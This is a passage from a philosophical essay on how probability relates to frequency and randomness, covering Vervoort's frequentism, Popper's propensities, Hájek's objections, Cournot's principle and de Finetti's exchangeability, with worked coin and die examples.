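A fair coin meets this condition, since someone who knows all the earlier tosses still gives heads a probability of one half. Tomorrow's weather does not, because a fine day today makes a fine day tomorrow more likely. The weather several months ahead may well meet it, so the same kind of event can be random when predicted months ahead and only mildly unpredictable a day ahead.

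None of this requires indeterminism. In a chaotic system, starting states too similar for instruments to tell apart soon lead to quite different outcomes. Forecasting further ahead then requires exponentially more accurate starting data. The calculation may also take too long.

For Eagle, one person's ignorance is not enough to make something random, because he judges predictability by what a scientific community can do with its best theory. In an example he takes from Timothy Williamson, a weak chess player cannot foresee a much better opponent's moves. The moves are still not random, because the opponent belongs to the same community and knows what he is doing. The community's limits are facts about its predictors and do not vary with anyone's opinion.

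Eagle remarks that von Mises could not have used this definition. Von Mises defined probability in terms of randomness, so it would have been circular for him to define randomness in terms of probability, as Eagle does. Vervoort can use it because his definition of probability requires only that the frequencies stabilize. He adds unpredictability afterwards to separate the genuine cases from the trivial ones.

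### The drumhead die

Vervoort tests his account on a machine. A soft plastic cube, 20 centimetres across and numbered like a die, sits exactly in the middle of a drumhead. When someone presses a button, a metal pin strikes the drumhead from below, and the cube turns over once or twice and lands. Alice, who cannot see the pin, presses the button 10,000 times and finds no pattern, while the frequency of each face approaches 1/6. She concludes that the machine is probabilistic, as any physicist would.

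Bob built the device so that its pin moves through 20,000 positions in a fixed order and then starts again. Each position always produces the same face. For example, position 565 always gives a one. About a sixth of the positions lead to each face, and Bob has arranged them so that the series looks disordered, but he can predict every toss.

Vervoort answers the question of whether the machine is random by saying that Alice and Bob are doing different experiments. The pin is hidden in Alice's experiment, where the probability of a one is 1/6. Bob can see the pin, and the probability of a one given that it is at position 565 is 1. Neither probability depends on anyone's beliefs, and a robot could measure both. Vervoort says the same about a camera that films an ordinary die just before it stops. Someone who sees the film gives a six a probability of 0 or 1, but this is the frequency of sixes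 among throws that produce a certain picture, not among all throws.

This succeeds as a defence of the numbers. Bob would agree that a sixth of all tosses give a one, and Alice would agree about position 565 if she could see the pin. They are talking about two different frequencies, and both are correct. Kolmogorov (1969) likewise called an event random only with respect to a given set of conditions.

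It is much less convincing as an account of unpredictability. If Bob watches the pin while Alice presses the button, he can predict the toss and she cannot, even though there is only one pin, one cube and one toss. We can call this two experiments only if the apparatus includes what each of them can see.

Vervoort makes the problem worse by pointing out that Alice could discover the secret without seeing the pin. If she records 40,000 tosses, she will notice that the second half repeats the first, and from then on she can read the next outcome off her list. The machine is then predictable to her because of what she has learnt, although the button, the pin, the cube and her view of them are unchanged. Vervoort could add her notebook to the observing system, but then "a different experiment" would just mean "a predictor with different information", which is what Eagle's analysis makes explicit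 from the beginning.

Eagle's approach also implies that, if Alice and Bob belong to the same community, her judgement that the machine is random was reasonable but wrong, like the weak chess player's. Von Mises would have agreed that it was wrong, since a rule that picks tosses 565, 20,565, 40,565 and so on selects only ones. Vervoort, by contrast, thinks she was right about her own set-up. Separately, he takes cases like this as a hint that quantum events may have hidden causes too.

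### A series with memory

Vervoort considers place selection superfluous, citing a proof by the philosopher Donald Gillies that Kolmogorov's axioms follow from the convergence of frequencies alone. In *The concept of probability in physics*, an earlier version of his account, Vervoort writes that Gillies "actually proves" that randomness does not require place selection. The proof is sound for finitely many outcomes, but a simple example shows that Vervoort's conclusion does not follow from it.

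A fair toss decides which side of a coin faces up at the start. Before each trial, someone shuffles ten cards, one of them marked, and draws one. They turn the coin over if the card is marked and otherwise leave it alone. The outcome is the side then facing up, so each outcome repeats the last one with probability 0.9.

The frequency of heads settles at one half. Successive outcomes are not independent, but the link between them fades quickly. The correlation between two outcomes k trials apart is 0.8ᵏ, and adding these up makes the variance of the frequency larger than a fair coin's by a factor that approaches

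1 + 2(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 9.

The typical error is therefore about 1.5/√n, compared with 0.5/√n for a fair coin. After 10,000 trials it is 0.015. The frequency settles more slowly than a fair coin's but follows the same square-root rule, so for any δ, some number of trials will very probably be enough.

The probability of two heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, whereas treating the tosses as independent would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For ten heads in a row, the probability is about 0.19, but assuming independence would give less than 0.001.

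| Series | Frequency of heads | Frequency of two heads in a row | Frequency of heads just after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Coin and ten cards | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Strict alternation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three series satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms. With the cards, for example, the four possible pairs of outcomes have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, which add up to 1, as the axioms require. The axioms do not include independence, so a proof that convergence yields the axioms cannot show that convergence yields independence. Von Mises derived independence from the randomness axiom.

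Requiring unpredictability excludes strict alternation, since anyone can predict that series, but whether it excludes the coin and cards depends on how strong the requirement is. If an outcome is unpredictable whenever nobody can be certain of it, the coin and cards pass, and Vervoort has to count them as genuinely probabilistic even though a gambler who always bets that the last outcome will repeat wins nine times in ten. If he requires randomness in Eagle's sense, they fail, because knowing the last outcome changes the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1. (They come close to passing twenty trials ahead, when the probability of seeing the present side again is down to 0.506.) But requiring that past outcomes never change the probability of the next one means requiring independence, which amounts to von Mises's demand that heads have the same frequency after any run of earlier outcomes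 as it has overall. This strong form of unpredictability therefore reintroduces place selection rather than making it redundant.

Vervoort might object that the card trials do not repeat the same conditions, since the coin sometimes starts heads up and sometimes tails up. But by his own criterion, conditions are the same if stable frequencies emerge, and here they do. If he tightened the criterion to require that earlier outcomes not affect later ones, an experimenter would have to check this by comparing the trials that follow heads with those that follow tails, and that comparison is a place selection.

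It is better for a frequentist who drops the randomness axiom to openly admit, as Steeger does, that the theory no longer explains what makes events random. People then have to assume independence separately and test it case by case.

### Which axioms follow from frequencies

Vervoort claims that his account has the advantage of turning Kolmogorov's axioms into theorems. Steeger gives a short derivation of the basic ones. A frequency is never negative, so neither is its limit. An event that occurs at every trial has frequency 1. If two events cannot occur together, the number of trials with one or the other is the sum of the numbers for each, so their frequencies add, and so do the limits, which gives finite additivity. The rule for conditional probability also follows, because among the trials where B occurs, the frequency of A is the frequency of "A and B" divided by the frequency of B,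 and this ratio converges as long as the frequency of B has a limit above zero.

The derivation assumes that all the events have limiting frequencies, which they may not. Bas van Fraassen's *Relative Frequencies* (1977) gives a counterexample, which he credits to Rubin. In a version with two coins, the tosses fall into blocks, each as long as all the earlier blocks together. The second coin lands heads on every even-numbered toss. The first coin matches it in odd-numbered blocks and shows the opposite face in even-numbered ones. Each coin's frequency of heads tends to one half. But both coins land heads together on half the tosses of an odd-numbered block and on none in an even-numbered block, so the frequency of a double head keeps swinging between about 1/6 and 1/3. Vervoort's first definition requires the frequencies of all outcomes to settle, so it rules this case out if the experiment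 counts the four possible pairs as its outcomes, but not if it only tracks each coin separately.

Kolmogorov's full theory also includes countable additivity. If no two events in an infinite list can occur together, the probability that one of them occurs must equal the sum of their probabilities. Limiting frequencies break this rule. Van Fraassen imagines an endless series of days, with one event that happens only on day 1, another that happens only on day 2, and so on. Each event happens only once, so each has a limiting frequency of 0, and these frequencies sum to 0. But one of the events happens every day, so the limiting frequency of days on which any of them happens is 1.

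Van Fraassen concluded that probabilities cannot simply be limiting frequencies, and the example does refute the unrestricted claim that they are. It is a weaker objection to Vervoort's second definition, which uses ratios from a finite number of trials with a finite list of outcomes. Those ratios add up exactly, and the problem arises only when n goes to infinity. Mathematicians do need the stronger rule, countable additivity. Given the other axioms, it is equivalent to Kolmogorov's axiom of continuity, which according to *Beyond finite additivity* is indispensable for proving the strong law of large numbers. A frequentist can add the rule as an assumption. Steeger suggests justifying it by the usual practice of describing nature as continuous, and notes that Kolmogorov himself called his restriction to probabilities that obey the rule arbitrary.

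Continuous quantities are harder for Vervoort's definitions, although he thinks the definitions carry over to them without difficulty. Van Fraassen considers a machine gun that fires point-sized bullets at a target forever, where the probability of hitting any region is proportional to its area. The points the bullets hit have a total area of zero, so the probability of hitting one of them should be 0, but the frequency is 1. The remedy is to consider fewer regions. Van Fraassen proves that for any countable collection of regions, there is a possible series of shots in which every region's frequency equals its probability. Since real bullets have a width and no instrument can pick out a single point, a countable collection is enough for any possible measurement.

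## Chance as the cause of frequencies, not their definition

Von Mises and Vervoort define a coin's probability by the frequencies it produces. Many philosophers instead hold that the coin and the way people toss it have a chance of heads at every single toss. They argue that this chance explains why the frequency settles, and that the frequency is only evidence of it. Chance in this sense is a feature of the world, not of anyone's beliefs.

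Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, distinguishes a random process, whose outcomes occur by chance, from a random product, which is a disorderly series of outcomes, however it came about. A random process can have a very orderly product, as when a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row. Rolling two dice repeatedly and writing 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else is also a random process, but the record is nearly all 0s. Eagle describes frequentism as an attempt to reduce the randomness of processes to that of products, and doubts that it can succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a coin showing heads looks the same whether someone tossed it or placed it that way up, so whether heads occurred by chance depends on the process. Two trials that are alike in every relevant respect should therefore have the same chances, even if nobody ever runs a third.

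### Popper's two dice

Karl Popper was a frequentist for many years. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (Popper, 1996), which he worked on in the 1950s, he sets out the objection he came to think decisive.

Suppose a loaded die lands six a quarter of the time, and someone throws it thousands of times but uses a fair die for three of the throws. Popper expects everyone to agree that the probability of a six on each of those three throws is 1/6. Yet they belong to a series in which the frequency of sixes is 1/4, and in a series of 10,000 throws they lower the expected frequency by only 0.000025.

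A frequentist can answer that the three throws also belong to the long series that somebody could produce with the fair die, in which sixes would have a frequency of 1/6. Popper would once have given this answer himself, but later found it "utterly unsatisfactory". The fair die is only ever thrown three times, and the frequency of sixes among three throws can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. We prefer the imaginary series to the real one only because we know which die the thrower is holding. So the frequentist has to add a rule that a series counts only if the same generating conditions produce all its members. But if the conditions determine which series counts, Popper argued, we may as well say that the probability is a property of the conditions. A throw can then have a probability even if it is the only one ever made. Popper called this property a propensity, the disposition of a chance set-up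 to produce its outcomes with certain frequencies.

The argument works against frequentists who want to give single throws a probability. Von Mises did not, so he could reply that the three throws have none. Vervoort has already accepted Popper's extra rule by defining probability for a test object under fixed conditions, and he doesn't mind if people call the result a propensity. But he still takes the probability to be the frequency that the fair die shows or would show, whereas Popper thinks a single throw already has a probability, and the frequency results from it. The two-dice example doesn't settle this disagreement, since both views give the fair die a probability of 1/6.

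Popper's view fits the way people investigate a suspicious die, because they treat the frequency of a result as a symptom of something in the die. If sixes keep turning up a quarter of the time, they suspect a piece of lead inside, make more throws, and look for the centre of gravity, perhaps with X-rays.

A frequency is a reliable symptom of the underlying chance only if the trials are independent, as Popper showed with a game he called Red or Blue. A gambler bets a shilling on every toss of a fair coin, on credit. After each toss the bank records Red if the gambler owes it money and Blue otherwise. Apart from the first few tosses, the chance of Red after any given toss is very nearly one half. But if they toss once a second for a year, one colour will more likely than not take up over ten of the twelve months. Someone who estimated the chance of Red from that year's record would probably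 be badly wrong. Popper argued that the bank repeats its observations without repeating the experiment, because each toss starts from the debt that the last one left. To repeat the experiment, the gambler has to start a new game with nothing owed. Over many such games of the same length, about half would end on Red.

### Hájek's arguments

Frequentists can identify probability with the frequency in the trials that actually happen, or with the frequency that would result if the trials went on forever. Alan Hájek gave fifteen arguments against the first view in *"Mises Redux" — Redux* (1996) and fifteen against the second in *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009). He thought many of the second set might refute the view on their own. Even Pruss (2012), in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, considers fourteen of those fifteen strong against the standard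 version of the view.

If probability is actual frequency, no coin tossed an odd number of times in total is fair. A coin tossed 1,001 times and then melted down, for example, cannot have landed heads exactly half the time. A coin tossed only once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1. Pruss adds that quantum physics allows irrational probabilities, whereas every finite frequency is a ratio of whole numbers.

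Vervoort's finite precision deals with most of this. Every measurement in physics has a margin of error, and 500 heads in 1,001 tosses is a frequency of 0.4995, which is one half for any ordinary purpose. A ratio can also approximate an irrational number as closely as anyone likes. But finite precision doesn't help with a coin that is tossed only once. For that case, Vervoort has to appeal to tosses that people could have made, which exposes him to Hájek's second set of arguments.

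One of these is about order. If heads has a limiting frequency of 1/2 in an endless series of tosses, we can change the limit by listing the same outcomes in a different order. For example, we can list the first two heads, then the first tail, then the next two heads, then the second tail, and so on. Every toss has a place in the new list, because neither heads nor tails ever run out, but the frequency of heads now tends to 2/3. Other orders give any limit from 0 to 1. Von Mises could insist on the order in which the tosses happen, which is reasonable for one coin. But the atoms in a lump of radium exist side by side, and it isn't obvious that any one way of listing them is the right one. Vervoort can ignore the problem, because reordering 1,001 tosses with 500 heads doesn't change the number of heads.

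A more serious objection is that there may be no fact about what endless tossing would produce. If a coin is never tossed, and the outcome of a toss is a matter of chance, then nothing makes it true that the coin would have landed heads rather than tails. Similarly, an endless series of tosses might have gone many different ways, some with different limiting frequencies and some with none. Hájek adds that tossing a coin forever might require different laws of nature.

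Vervoort replies that the claim about endless series can be read factually, as saying that the longer people continue a series, the closer its frequency comes to some number. Countless experiments confirm this. He also uses his comparison with the electric field to argue that claims about what would happen are harmless. The comparison fails because the equations of electromagnetism determine what force a charge would experience, but a chance of one half does not determine what frequency a coin would show, even in a finite series. Making the series finite therefore does not remove the objection.

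The last argument against defining chance as frequency is that a fair coin could land heads every time. In n tosses, all heads has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, the same as any other particular series. Von Mises could consistently reply that if a coin landed heads forever, its probability of heads would be 1, and that anyone who still called it fair would be assuming the kind of chance he rejected. So for endless series, neither side can refute the other.

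Vervoort is in a weaker position, because he identifies probability with the frequency in a long but finite series. The usual calculations, which frequentists accept, imply that a fair coin occasionally produces a long series with a misleading frequency. In those cases, his definition gives the wrong probability.

### Overwhelmingly probable but not guaranteed

It is easy to work out how often. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the typical error in the frequency of heads is 0.005, so an error of 0.02 is four times the typical size. The bell curve gives

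P(|k/10,000 − 1/2| > 0.02) ≈ 0.00006,

or about 6 in 100,000. If 100,000 laboratories each tossed a fair coin 10,000 times, we should expect about six of them to find a frequency below 0.48 or above 0.52. Their coins and methods would be no different from anyone else's. Each of the six could toss its coin more often, and with 100,000 tosses the probability of so large an error falls to about one in 10³⁶. But it never reaches zero, since however many tosses there are, they could all be heads.

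For independent tosses, a coin has a chance of one half of landing heads if its frequency of heads in a long series would *very probably* be close to one half, as we would expect from the law of large numbers. But this cannot repair the definition of chance as frequency, because "very probably" already refers to a chance.

In *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, Rosenthal (2006) argues that Popper cannot use frequencies to explain what a propensity is, for the same reason that a finite frequency definition fails. A lump of sugar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water under normal conditions. If a propensity is a disposition to produce certain frequencies, then a fair die should likewise show sixes a sixth of the time if someone threw it often enough. But we can only say that it probably would. Popper sometimes wrote instead that a propensity shows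 itself in the result of a single throw, though that result also occurs only with a certain probability.

### Kolmogorov's rules and Cournot's principle

Kolmogorov left probability undefined in his axioms, but in the same 1933 book he gave two rules for applying it. Both assume conditions that people can repeat any number of times and an event that may or may not occur under them.

(a) Over many repetitions, people can be practically sure that the frequency of A will come very close to P(A).

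(b) In a single trial, they can be practically sure that A will not happen, provided that P(A) is very small.

Vervoort thinks these rules put Kolmogorov very close to von Mises, whom Kolmogorov credited as his main inspiration. The first rule does, but the second gives a probability a practical meaning for a single trial, which von Mises refused to do.

The second rule is a version of Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. The principle is that an event of very small probability, specified in advance, will not happen. When trials are independent, it also yields the first rule. We treat the whole series of 10,000 tosses as one trial of a larger experiment. A frequency more than 0.02 from one half is then a single event with a probability of 0.00006, and if we count that as very small, we can be practically certain that it won't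 occur. Shen explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* that this avoids the circularity, because "highly improbable" now means something we may disregard, and we don't need another frequency to define it.

The event has to be named in advance because something very improbable happens whenever anyone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times. Every possible record of the tosses has a probability of about one in 10³⁰¹, and one of them has to occur. Shen imagines a casino that buys shuffled cards from a factory. The factory's inspectors want to reject badly shuffled packs, but a good shuffle is as likely to leave the cards in perfect order as in any other particular order. On what grounds can they reject one pack and pass another?

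Shen answers that an improbable result counts against a hypothesis if it is also simple to describe, such as 1,000 tails in a row. If the pattern is simple enough, nobody has to have named it in advance. Suppose a series of 1,000 tosses looks random until somebody notices that every third outcome alternates between heads and tails. Most people would then rightly stop believing that the coin was fair. There are few enough simple patterns to account for all of them at once. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions are at most 100 binary digits long. If each one describes an event with a probability below 1/2²⁰⁰, the probability that any of these events occurs is below 1/2⁹⁹. The alternating pattern has a probability of about 1/2³³², so it qualifies if its description is short enough. The length of a description depends on the language used, and Shen admits that the whole scheme is rather vague.

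Taken literally, Cournot's principle can also contradict itself. If 0.00006 counts as very small, the principle implies, for each of the 100,000 laboratories, that its frequency will not stray. But the probability that none strays is only about 0.002. If that counts as very small too, the principle also implies that at least one will. To avoid this, we must choose a stricter threshold when we consider more trials. The French mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million for everyday life. He observed that newspapers reported strange accidents to a few Parisians every day, yet a person who feared every such accident could not live normally.

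Shen therefore treats the principle as advice about which dangers to ignore and which hypotheses to give up. This is enough to make claims about chance testable. A laboratory that finds a frequency of 0.6 in 10,000 tosses should conclude that its coin is biased or that something was wrong with the tossing. But if chances are supposed to exist whether or not people do, we cannot explain what a chance is by giving advice about when people may feel certain.

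### Laws that require random series

The connection between probabilities and frequencies can also be made exact. Dawid mentions a proposal to interpret a statistical model as claiming only that the events it assigns probability 1 will occur. For independent tosses of a fair coin, one of these events is that the frequency of heads converges to 1/2. Dawid worries that this discards too much of the model, which also assigns probabilities to individual tosses.

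Jeffrey Barrett and Eddy Keming Chen build a similar idea into the laws of nature in *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws*. An ordinary probabilistic law makes an endless series of heads improbable but still permits it. Barrett and Chen propose that a law could instead restrict the whole history of the world by requiring certain endless series of outcomes to be Martin-Löf random for given probabilities. *A refinement of the argument of local realism versus quantum mechanics* (2023) relies on a theorem by Kohtaro Tadaki that if a series is Martin-Löf random for the probabilities P, then every outcome a has the limiting frequency P(a). This holds even if no computer could calculate the probabilities. Such a law would therefore make endless heads from a fair coin physically impossible.

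This gets rid of the circle because the law requires the frequency to settle, not just to settle *very probably*. Martin-Löf's tests do use probabilities, but here they can simply be numbers that determine which series pass, with no prior physical meaning.

Barrett and Chen also consider a law under which outcomes occur one at a time, through a special kind of chance that can produce only random series. They prefer the law that restricts whole histories, but that law fixes the frequency directly, so a chance at each toss no longer causes it. In *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics* (2026), they and Josiah Lopez-Wild apply the approach to Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory.

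A law that only requires the endless series of outcomes to be Martin-Löf random permits every finite record that anybody could collect. Changing the first million outcomes of a random series leaves it random, so a random series can begin with a million heads. A physicist who found a million heads and wanted to reject the law would still need something like Cournot's principle.

### Whether a propensity is more than a name

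Popper anticipated the complaint that propensities explain nothing. He had introduced them to explain why frequencies settle, but a frequentist could say that he had merely added a new word and the image of a die with an urge to land on six. On this view, saying that a coin's frequency of heads settles at one half because of its propensity explains no more than saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

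Popper replied that people could once have said the same of forces. Physicists observe accelerations, not the forces that explain them, yet the concept of force is useful because it directs them to a hidden property of the world. Rosenthal finds this too vague to help. A theory of forces that varied at random would use the concept of probability without explaining it. Popper also described propensities as weights attached to possibilities, but saying that one outcome has more weight than another just means that it is more probable.

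Rosenthal considers two ways to keep propensities. One is to accept chance as a basic concept that nobody can define. Then it remains unexplained why chances obey the rules of probability and what they have to do with frequencies. The other, which Hugh Mellor and David Lewis developed, is to define chance by its connection with reasonable belief. Lewis's Principal Principle is, roughly,

C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x,

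where C is a reasonable person's degree of belief before any evidence comes in, and E is evidence that bears on A only through its chance. Someone who knows that a coin has a chance of one half at each of 10,000 independent tosses should therefore be 99.994 per cent confident that the frequency of heads will be within 0.02 of one half. If it turns out to be 0.6, they have excellent reason to doubt that the chance was one half. This explains how frequencies can be evidence of chances without defining them. Rosenthal's complaint is that it tells us nothing about chances except that they ought to guide belief, and leaves obscure how anything in nature could have that authority.

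"Propensity" is an empty word if the only reason for giving a coin a propensity of one half is that half its tosses land heads. "Force" would be empty too if it meant only "whatever makes things accelerate". Force explains the motion of planets because Newton's law of gravitation lets us calculate it from masses and distances, without first measuring the acceleration. Some chances meet the same standard. If an electron has a definite spin in one direction, standard quantum mechanics gives each result of a spin measurement at right angles to that direction a probability of one half. The calculation uses the electron's state and the choice of measurement, not a record of past results. Popper accepted this sort of test, writing that his interpretation would have to be judged by its success in quantum theory. A propensity of 1/6 for a die needs similar support from the mechanics of the die and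 the throw.

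## Stable frequencies as a consequence of exchangeable belief

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) thought that people could fully understand stable frequencies without attributing chances or propensities to coins. He held that a probability is one person's degree of belief. He proved that anyone who considers the order of a coin's tosses irrelevant must expect the frequency of heads to settle, and must learn from past tosses as if the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of heads.

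### Belief as a betting price

De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, measured a degree of belief by a price. Someone who would pay 30 lire for a bet that returns 100 lire if an event occurs, and would sell the same bet for 30, believes in the event to degree 0.3. People may choose their own prices, as long as no opponent can combine bets to guarantee a profit. Suppose someone prices bets on a win, a draw and a loss at 40, 20 and 30 lire. An opponent can buy all three for 90 lire and is sure to collect 100. If the prices are 50, 20 and 40 lire, the opponent can sell all three bets for 110 and pay out 100. The prices therefore have to add up to 100, and the addition rule for probabilities follows in the same way. De Finetti compared such rules to logic, which people can use to work out what follows from their opinions but not which opinions to have.

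He also thought limiting frequencies were useless as a guide to betting. If infant mortality in a country fell towards zero forever, the limiting frequency of infant deaths would be zero, but no insurance company could set this year's premiums on that basis.

### The representation theorem

A series of trials is exchangeable for someone if reordering the outcomes never changes the probability they give the series. For coin tosses, this means the probability of a string depends only on how many heads and tails it contains. HHTTHTH must be as probable as HTHHTHT, because both have four heads and three tails. As Dawid notes, someone who thought the coin was wearing down in a way that favoured heads would not accept this.

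Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If the first 100 tosses give 75 heads, most people will raise their probability of heads on the next toss, which they could not do if they considered the tosses independent. Exchangeability also requires less than the "identical conditions" that frequentists ask for. In Dawid's example, students taking an examination differ in ability, but someone who cannot tell the strong from the weak can still treat their results as exchangeable. If that person then learns that one student, Karl, is particularly bright, the overall failure rate is no longer the right probability that Karl will fail. Only the person's information has changed, which is why *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) treats exchangeability as an expression of someone's information and not as a physical property of the series.

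De Finetti's representation theorem, which de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, combined with his philosophy of probability, concerns endless exchangeable series. For any such series there is a probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that

P(a given string of k heads and n − k tails) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. This is the probability we would get by drawing a coin from a bag of coins with different chances of heads, θ, and then tossing it independently. The distribution μ describes the contents of the bag, and the integral averages over the coins. Neither the bag nor the chances have to exist. The converse also holds, so, as *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) explains, there is no other way to construct an endless exchangeable series.

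We can see why the theorem is true by comparing the tosses to draws from an urn. Suppose someone learns that the first N tosses contain K heads, but not where they fall. If the tosses are exchangeable, every order is equally probable, so the first n tosses are like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, K of them marked "heads". When N is far larger than n, replacing the balls makes almost no difference, so any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads has a probability close to (K/N)ᵏ(1 − K/N)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Since the person doesn't know K/N, they average this probability over their opinions about K/N. As N grows, the average becomes the integral above. The "unknown chance" is therefore the long-run frequency, which the person is uncertain about.

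The urn also shows why the series has to be endless. If someone draws both balls from an urn holding one black and one white, the orders black-white and white-black are equally probable, so the series is exchangeable. But no mixture of independent draws can rule out both black-black and white-white. *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) discusses finite series of this kind.

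We can calculate how firmly a believer must expect the frequency to settle. Let fₘ and fₙ be the frequencies of heads after m tosses and after a larger number n. Exchangeability gives every pair of tosses the same joint probabilities, and multiplying out the square gives

average of (fₘ − fₙ)² = P(heads, then tails) × (1/m − 1/n).

In an infinite exchangeable series of tosses, the probability of heads then tails is at most 1/4. So anyone who considers the tosses exchangeable must expect the frequency of heads after 10,000 tosses to be typically within about 0.005 of the frequency after a million, whatever else they believe about the coin.

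The theorem implies that, with probability one, the frequency in an endless series converges and no place selection from a countable list changes the limit. Someone with exchangeable beliefs must therefore expect both of von Mises's axioms to hold. Strictly, this result requires countable additivity, which de Finetti did not demand of a coherent person. In *A Conversation with Eugenio Regazzini* (2012), Regazzini remarks that de Finetti knew many results would be neater with it. The calculation for m and n tosses doesn't need countable additivity, and it covers every series that anyone will observe.

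### The rule of succession

Suppose someone has no idea how the coin behaves and spreads their opinion evenly over all values of θ, which mathematicians call a uniform prior. The integral for a string with k heads in n tosses is then

k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!.

To find the probability that the next toss is heads, we divide the value for the string with one more head by the value for the string so far:

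P(heads next | k heads in n tosses) = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which goes back to Laplace. Before any tosses it gives 1/2, and after 75 heads in 100 tosses it gives 76/102, or about 0.745.

Other priors give other answers. A convenient family leads to (k + a)/(n + a + b), where a and b work like the numbers of heads and tails in an imaginary earlier record. The uniform prior has a = b = 1.

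| Starting opinion | Probability of heads at first | After 75 heads in 100 | After 7,500 heads in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.750 |
| Expects mostly tails (a = 1, b = 9) | 0.1 | 0.691 | 0.749 |
| Strongly expects a nearly fair coin (a = b = 100) | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.745 |
| Certain that the coin is fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first three people end up with similar probabilities, which explains how people who start with different opinions can come to agree even if the coin has no objective chance for them to discover. The fourth person never learns anything, even though their opinion is coherent.

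The uniform prior also makes it impossible to learn that a coin always lands heads. After 100 heads in a row, the rule gives the next head a probability of 101/102. But the probability that the next 10,000 tosses are all heads is only 101/10,101, or about 0.01, and the probability of heads for ever is zero, as it was at the start. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) traces this to the fact that the prior is continuous and gives no weight to any single value of θ. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.1 that the coin always lands heads, and spreads the rest evenly over the values of θ, will be about 92 per cent confident of it after 100 heads.

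*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* also credits de Finetti's theorem with solving David Hume's problem of induction, which asks why the future should resemble the past. This seems too generous, because someone who considers past and future tosses exchangeable has already decided that they are alike. Someone who expects the coin to behave differently after midnight can be just as coherent. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti himself did not regard exchangeability as a requirement of rationality.

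A judgement of exchangeability can also be bad. In the example of the coin and ten cards, each outcome repeats the last with probability 0.9, so HHTT has probability 0.0405 and HTHT has probability 0.0005. A person who considered the tosses exchangeable and started with a uniform prior would give heads a probability of one half after 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, even if the last toss was heads. More data would not help unless they gave up the judgement, because a person who treats every order as equally probable cannot learn from the order.

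De Finetti's remedy was partial exchangeability, which lets people sort trials into types and ignore the order only within each type. If we separate the tosses that follow heads from those that follow tails, we soon learn from the record how much the last outcome matters. But de Finetti's theory gives no rule for choosing the types.

Frequencies converge under an even weaker condition called stationarity, which means that the probability of any pattern is the same wherever in the series we start looking. The coin with the cards meets this condition, so its frequency also converges, but the limit is no longer a good forecast of the next toss for someone who has just seen the last one.

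### Jaynes on coins and widgets

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes also separated probabilities from frequencies, but he was less permissive than de Finetti. He thought a probability expresses how far the available information supports a hypothesis, so two people with the same information should assign the same probability. He considered a frequency a physical fact to measure and explain.

In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), Jaynes argued that a coin has no frequency of heads of its own. The frequency depends on the whole manner of tossing, including whether the tosser catches the coin or lets it bounce. With practice, someone can throw a coin so that it wobbles convincingly but never turns over, and get heads almost every time. The same coin can therefore have a frequency of heads near one half when one person tosses it and near one when another does. If we know only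 that somebody will toss it, we may reasonably give heads a probability of one half in both cases, since we have no reason to favour either side. That probability describes our information, and would poorly predict how often the skilled tosser gets heads.

Vervoort agrees about the coin, since his account treats the throwing hand as part of the experiment. But he thinks Jaynes's probabilities are really frequencies, and supports this with one of Jaynes's own examples. Eleven machines make widgets, and each fills its own box. Ten of the machines are good and make one defective widget in six, while the other is bad and makes one in three. Someone picks a box at random, takes out a widget and finds it defective. The problem is to find the probability that the box came from the bad machine.

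Jaynes treats this as a question about how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. Bayes's theorem gives

(1/11 × 1/3) / (1/11 × 1/3 + 10/11 × 1/6) = 1/6.

Vervoort has a robot repeat the procedure. In 6,600 rounds, it should pick the bad machine's box about 600 times and find about 200 defective widgets there. It should pick the other boxes about 6,000 times and find about 1,000. So about 200 of the 1,200 defective widgets, again 1/6, come from the bad machine. Vervoort could translate every example he examined into frequencies like these. He conjectures that every coherent subjective theory can be absorbed into a frequency theory, but he has not checked them systematically.

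The widget example is easy to translate into frequencies because the problem states the frequencies of defects and stipulates a random choice of box. The rule of succession is harder to translate. A robot could reproduce the rule's answer only by drawing from a supply of coins whose chances of heads were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person with a single unfamiliar coin has no such supply. Vervoort can reject the uniform prior as unscientific and report the observed frequency with its margin of error, but in such cases he would be refusing Jaynes's question rather than translating it. Jaynes also accepted some limits, and Vervoort quotes him as seeing little hope of using Bayes's theorem to judge theories such as Newton's numerically.

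### Why the world should comply

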